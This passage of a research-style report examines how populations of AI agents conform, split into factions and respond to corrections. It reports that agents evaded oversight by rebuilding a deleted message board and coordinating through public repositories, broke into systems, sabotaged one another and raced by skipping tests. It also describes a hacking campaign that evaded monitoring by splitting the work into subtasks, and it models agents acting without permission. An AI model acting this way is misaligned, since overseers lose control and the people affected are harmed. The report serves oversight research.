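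Similarity may also help explain both the unity among OpenAI's agents and the fighting among Anthropic's. On the message board, agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential information. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. In the fight over the server, each copy was likely to interpret interference as hostility and retaliate in much the same way. But once one copy thought of a truce, the others were likely to find the idea reasonable too. Anthropic did not test this explanation. A test would require mixing different models in one episode.

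Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But changing a context that agents share could affect all of them at once. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. Using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and supporting software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

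## Overseeing a population instead of a single system

A single prompt change can alter the behavior of thousands of agents if they share a model and most of their context. If the agents have come to differ in what they remember, whom they trust or how they weigh values, the same change may work on only some of them. An overseer who examines a single agent can't tell how many it worked on.

### What tests of single agents leave out

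Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They list six ways a group can fail even when one organisation controls every member. These include monoculture collapse, in which agents with similar models fail on the same inputs, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

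The Cooperative AI Foundation takes the same position. It quotes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which warns of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Hammond works at the foundation, so the two positions are not independent. One of the foundation's examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers divided the work into harmless-looking subtasks for separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring, which looked for harmful requests, failed to detect the campaign as a whole.

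*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) shows that testing one agent can be a misleading guide to how a population behaves. In its experiment, twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B acted as security analysts deciding whether to escalate or dismiss an alert about a large data transfer. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor log record was missing or had arrived late. A single agent dismissed them with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34. In a population, the gap grew to 0.28 in the opposite direction. When the evidence clearly favoured one answer, the population settled close to what a single agent preferred.

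The experiment shows that testing a single agent is least informative for borderline decisions, where small differences in how agents weigh their values also matter most. It can't show that such agents conform without encouragement, because the prompt rewarded them for matching their partner.

Willingness to accept human control may not carry over to groups either. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend a standard model in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who either approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent's estimate of the action's value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone it believes the person to be. It waits if

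$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent that is unsure of itself therefore defers, while one that is confident, or doubts the person's judgement, does not.

For example, with $\sigma$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5 the limit is 1, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.8 waits. Suppose two such agents' actions are worth an extra 0.5 if both act. If one agent acts, the other expects its action to add 1.3, so it acts too. The same holds in reverse, so two agents that would each have deferred alone can settle into acting without permission. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over to the group when the values of the actions add up, and that it can break down when they don't.

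### A correction that travels through peers

Suppose a company finds that its 100 agents skip a security check, and it sends a correction to two of them. Every agent that accepts the correction passes it on to five others at random. Agents that trust the source accept it 40% of the times they hear it. But 50 of the agents distrust the source, and they accept it only 10% of the time. If $z$ is the share of agents that eventually accept, each agent hears the correction $5z$ times on average, and

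$$z = 0.02 + 0.48\,(1-e^{-2z}) + 0.50\,(1-e^{-0.5z}).$$

The terms represent the two starting agents, the other 48 trusting agents and the 50 distrusting ones. The solution is $z$ = 0.32. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

| Arrangement | Trusting agents that accept | Distrusting agents that accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 agents trust the source | 80 of 100 | – | 80 |
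| 50 distrust it, and everyone mixes | 25 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 32 |
| 50 distrust it, and each camp hears only itself | 41 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 41 |
| 50 distrust it, and the company messages every agent three times | 39 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 53 |

Distrust in half the population also reduces acceptance of the correction in the other half, from 80% to 50%, because distrusting agents rarely pass it on. Separating the camps raises overall acceptance, but the correction then never reaches one of them. An overseer who watched only overall acceptance would count the separation as an improvement.

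The equation leaves out chance, which would sometimes make a correction that starts with two agents die out immediately. It also assumes that distrustful agents ignore the correction. If they instead moved away from it, as in Caticha and colleagues' learning rule, the correction could deepen the split.

Agents that trusted every correction would accept false ones too. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes distrust from vigilance, which means accepting valid corrections and resisting manipulation. Agents can be vigilant only if they can check corrections, for example through a signature that other agents can't forge.

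Agents that accept the same correction may still act on it differently. Suppose agents A and B put weights of 0.52 and 0.48 on safety and the rest on speed. Both refuse a proposal that gains 1 unit of safety and loses 1.1 units of speed. If a correction moves 0.03 of each agent's weight from speed to safety, A's weighted sum for this proposal becomes 0.55 − 0.495 = +0.055, and B's becomes 0.51 − 0.539 = −0.029, so A now approves and B still refuses. The agents no longer disagree about even trade-offs, but they now disagree about some slightly uneven ones.

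An overseer also can't reach an agreement with the whole population through one representative, because one agent's promise doesn't bind its peers or copies that start later. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents had coordinators, but no agent had the authority to call off the whole project.

How much this matters depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2026) distinguishes three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation can change every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules, but each controls only its own agents. Open environments have no central authority, so an overseer may be unable even to contact all the agents.

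### How quickly groups lose their independence

Overseers often use several agents as independent checks on one another, as in panels of AI judges. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* measures how long this independence lasts during discussion. In each run, 25 agents with different roles, such as nurse or accountant, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. All 25 ran on the same small model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. At the start, 12 agents were on each side and one was neutral.

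A different model read each agent's text and placed its stance $x_i$ on a seven-step scale from −1 to 1. It matched a human reader exactly on 62% of 1,473 texts and was at most one step away on 92.5%. The measure of diversity is the variance of the stances in round $t$,

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i^t-\bar{x}^t)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}^t$ is their average stance. Homogenization is a fall in this variance. The variance is 1 when the agents form two equal camps at the extremes and 0 when they all hold the same stance.

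The researchers paired each group with a solo run, in which the same agents started from the same first statements but then reread only their own text. On average, the variance fell from 0.573 to 0.324 in the solo runs and to 0.113 in the groups, so agents without any contact still lost more than half as much variance as the groups did. Some of the solo loss may come from the prompts, because only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the agent's stance. Still, groups ended less diverse than the matching solo runs in 98 of 108 comparisons.

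In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, and in 21 of those runs all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. If the agents had compromised by averaging their views, these balanced populations would have ended close to neutral. The agents rarely split into two lasting camps, even though 13 of the 25 were instructed to favour information that supported their beliefs.

The researchers then tested three ways of slowing the loss. With Private Anchor, each agent wrote a private reply as well as a public one and was prompted to lean on its own view. Order-balanced debate removed names, merged repeated arguments and restored arguments from a side that had nearly disappeared. Each agent in this debate answered twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and changed its stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. Role-grounded reasoning made each agent start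 from a concern specific to its role.

| Strategy | Average variance after 10 rounds | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs in which it never halved (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 3.88 | 19 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 3.95 | 17 |
| Role-grounded reasoning | 0.187 | 3.64 | 24 |

All three strategies delayed the halving of variance by about one round. This slightly understates their effect, because the averages leave out runs where the variance never halved. With Private Anchor, the delay appeared only in the public replies. The private replies lost half their variance as early as replies did without any strategy, though they also ended with more of it (0.169 against 0.113). Order-balanced debate preserved the most variety, but it blocks many changes of stance, which would preserve variety even if the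 agents reasoned no better.

The experiment suggests asking agents for their judgements before they read each other's, since 62–69% of the groups' total loss had occurred by the second round. It doesn't show that these groups would make worse judges, because the topics have no correct answers.

### What to log and how often

A useful log records the whole distribution of answers, not only the average. If a population of 100 is split into two equal camps, a random sample of five agents misses one camp about 6% of the time, and a sample of ten about 0.1% of the time. Logging who agrees with whom and who adopts whose suggestions lets overseers calculate order parameters like those of Caticha and colleagues, which show whether trust and opinion have begun to align.

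In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) study groups of agents that review code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds. They track the variance of the agents' scores, the distance between the average score and the nearest end of the scale, and the change in the average from one round to the next. In most settings the variance fell by at least half. The average also drifted towards an extreme, which they call polarization, though they mean that the whole group leans one way, not that it splits into two opposed camps. Changes in the average shrank too, which they call inertia. But changes shrink in any process that settles down, so this alone doesn't show that a group would resist correction.

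Ordinary logs can also reveal how a population would respond to pressure it hasn't yet faced. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, each agent remembered five partners' choices. From periods without any attack, they calculated $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses an alert when $d$ of those five choices were dismissals. Suppose $k$ of $N$ agents are then replaced with attackers that always dismiss, and the rest dismiss with probability $m$. The chance that a remembered choice is a dismissal is about

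$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m+k}{N},$$

and the forecast is the value of $m$ that reproduces itself:

$$m = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

For two, four and five attackers among 12 agents, the forecasts were 0.599, 0.654 and 0.680, and the measured values were 0.606, 0.658 and 0.685. Forecasts for populations of 24 and 48 agents also fell within the researchers' tolerance of 0.05. That tolerance is generous, since a constant guess of 0.65 would also have been within 0.05 of those three measured values. The method worked for one small model on one kind of task. Three other models gave nearly the same answer whatever their peers did, so their answers varied too little to test the method.

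The right sampling rate depends on how quickly agents exchange messages. If a group can lose most of its diversity in two rounds, daily sampling is too infrequent for agents that exchange hundreds of messages a day. Short observation periods can also miss slow changes. Magistrali and Shani call a population captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents choose dismissal for three rounds in a row. With six attackers and visible reasoning, none of four populations reached that point within 20 rounds, but capture did occur in 60-round runs. After the researchers removed the attackers from four captured populations, all four recovered but later crossed the threshold again. A single good reading after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last.

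Decision logs can also hide agents' preferences. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models groups in which a proposal passes unless a member vetoes it, as at meetings under the Antarctic Treaty. The record is the same whether a member stands aside because it mildly supports the proposal but sees no benefit in saying so, or because it opposes the proposal but finds the drawbacks of a veto too great or fears losing future cooperation.

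A decision counts as apparent consensus if at least one member stood aside, whether or not that member was opposed. Suppose a log of 100 passed decisions records a member standing aside in 10, active support from everyone in 30, and neither in the other 60. The share of apparent consensus could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The model describes states and simple learning programs, not language models, so it shows that a record of agreement can hide opposition, but not that this happens in AI populations. The possibility is still a reason for overseers to log silence separately from approval and to ask agents for their views privately.

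### Labels, contacts and memory

Hiding identity labels prevented factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' voting games. This works less well once agents know each other. In Chen's populations, favouritism faded only when the agents also received new names.

However, anonymity makes cheating harder to punish. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the opposite, helping agents recognize each other and build reputations so that cheating has consequences. An operator could combine the two approaches by giving agents individual names but no group labels, and recording their model families only in its own logs.

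The evidence on changing which agents hear each other is less clear. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, groups in which everyone read everyone ended with a variance of 0.075, while groups in which each agent read about six others ended at 0.165 in one type of network and 0.097 in another. No network prevented the loss of variance, and the number of contacts alone doesn't explain the differences. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model to LLM agents and finds that weaker influence protects a group from manipulation but makes agreement harder to reach. It proposes reducing the influence of agents that prove unreliable, which made manipulation much less successful while preserving cooperation.

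Letting agents see each other's reasons can help or harm. In Magistrali and Shani's populations, three attackers with persuasive arguments raised dismissals of one alert by 0.21 when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but had almost no effect when those reasons were visible. On the other alert, visible reasons weakened the attackers' influence but made agents more likely to dismiss the alert even without an attack. Populations that saw genuine reasons were captured an average of 39 rounds earlier than those that saw random words of the same length.

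Nobody appears to have tested limits on shared memory separately from other measures. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers indirect support for such limits. In its model, a false claim starts to spread through a group if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\beta$ is how readily agents pass the claim on, $\rho(A)$ measures how well connected the group is, and $\delta$ is how quickly agents correct the claim. Later corrections worked less well because the claim had already entered many agents' contexts. Detecting false claims did not reliably contain them unless the system also isolated them or returned to an earlier state.

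Limiting official memory also doesn't stop agents from creating their own. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The foundation also reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. Deleting memory can remove corrections as well as errors, so it may bring back behaviour an overseer had already fixed.

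### Resets, model mixes and committed agents

Experiments have given mixed results on whether a population recovers when its source of error disappears. In hiring groups, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed the instructions. In Magistrali and Shani's populations, by contrast, average behaviour returned close to its original level after five or even thirty rounds of attack.

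The difference may come from memory and how long each population was observed. The hiring runs lasted only five rounds, so Ganesh and colleagues could follow the bias for at most three rounds after its source was gone. The security analysts met about two partners per round and remembered five, so they forgot the attackers' choices within a few rounds. The response curve fitted to the analysts also had only one stable level of dismissal to return to. Some populations have two stable states, like the 50 Gemma agents that kept an opinion after the stubborn agents promoting it had left.

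Resetting agents to a common version should work best if an operator resets all of them at once. In a strongly conformist population, a few reset agents would probably adopt the majority's position again. A full reset would still leave shared files and code unchanged, and it would give every agent the same weaknesses.

Mixing different models does less to avoid shared weaknesses than one might expect. Ganesh and colleagues found the same problems in groups that combined several open model families as in groups with one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how differently a set of models will fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews studies in which diversity helped but left errors far from independent, and cites evidence that models' errors become more alike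 as the models become more capable.

How agents treat each other's claims may matter more than which models they run on. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the choice of models affected how far false claims spread at first, but a system that adjusted trust based on checked claims reduced the spread in every mix of models. It worked less well when more than 30% of the checks were wrong. Agents in mixed groups could also form camps by model family if they can see the family names.

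Seeding a population with committed agents can change a convention, but the number required varies greatly between models. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, increasing the number of committed agents from two to five raised the average probability of dismissal only from 0.61 to 0.68, and even with six, the effect faded once the committed agents left. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), two of ten agents received extra instructions meant to shift the group towards treating people as individuals. The other eight did not adopt the behaviour, and the two scored far worse than the rest on the paper's measure of pathological behaviour. Where seeding does work, an attacker could use the same number of agents to move the population in another direction.

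### Disagreement as a safeguard

A safeguard with several stages works best when the stages fail on different cases. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their errors are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of flaws get past both, and if they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing. Hammond and colleagues, among others, have warned that similar agents can react to the same information at the same time, spread shared errors and oversee each other poorly.

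The idea predates LLM agents. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule, each may gain while society does worse than it would with noisier but independent judgements, as recounted in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

In the code-review groups that Ganesh and colleagues studied, review reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But among the programs that reviewers rated ready for use, some kinds of flaw became more common over successive rounds, and many of these were the same for different models. Agents writing unrelated programs could therefore leave the same flaw in all of them, and an attacker who found it in one program could exploit it in the others.

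Disagreement might also block coordinated misconduct like the July 2026 attack, which almost no agent openly opposed. But it helps only if agents disagree about whether such conduct is acceptable. Agents that form factions around model names or programming languages have no particular reason to report an attack. An agent that disapproves also has to say so where a peer or a person can see it.

Division among agents can lead to sabotage, as it did when Anthropic gave three copies incompatible instructions, and it makes compliance with corrections uneven. Camps can also race each other. If a company gives credit to whichever camp finishes first, each camp saves time by skipping a test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and neither gains a lead. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report lists this kind of conflict between individual and collective interests among its six failure modes, and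 says it can occur even when one organisation governs all the agents.

Carichon and colleagues argue that pressure to conform can produce groupthink and spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable, while unequal rewards encourage deception and sabotage. They therefore want researchers to treat alignment as a social process and test it in groups of agents. Their proposed remedies include sharing information equally, using outside judges and narrowing the gap between winners and losers. They base these on research about people and report no experiments with AI agents.

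Uniform agents are simpler to correct because one tested change can apply to all of them, but one mistake can also affect them all. The Cooperative AI Foundation is especially concerned about agents that have no lasting harmful goal but turn harmful in a particular context. If thousands of them work in the same code repository, a single feature of that repository could turn them all harmful. The foundation recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. It doesn't favour division among agents for its own sake, and warns that agents trained to resist bad influences could become too attached to their own goals and harder to correct.

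*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises the question of whether economies of AI agents should deliberately encourage different objectives to limit simultaneous failures. This is risky, because a safeguard needs agents to differ in what they notice rather than in their objectives. Two reviewers can have unrelated blind spots and still both stop when a person tells them to. An operator could try to get both varied judgements and reliable stopping by collecting each agent's judgement before the agents talk and sending stop instructions directly to each one.

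No experiment has yet tested this combination, and its two parts may conflict. Agents that doubt their peers enough to check their work may also doubt a correction those peers pass on, so a direct, verifiable channel from the overseer becomes more important. An organisation can build such a channel for its own agents, but in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, it would need the cooperation of everyone else who runs agents there.
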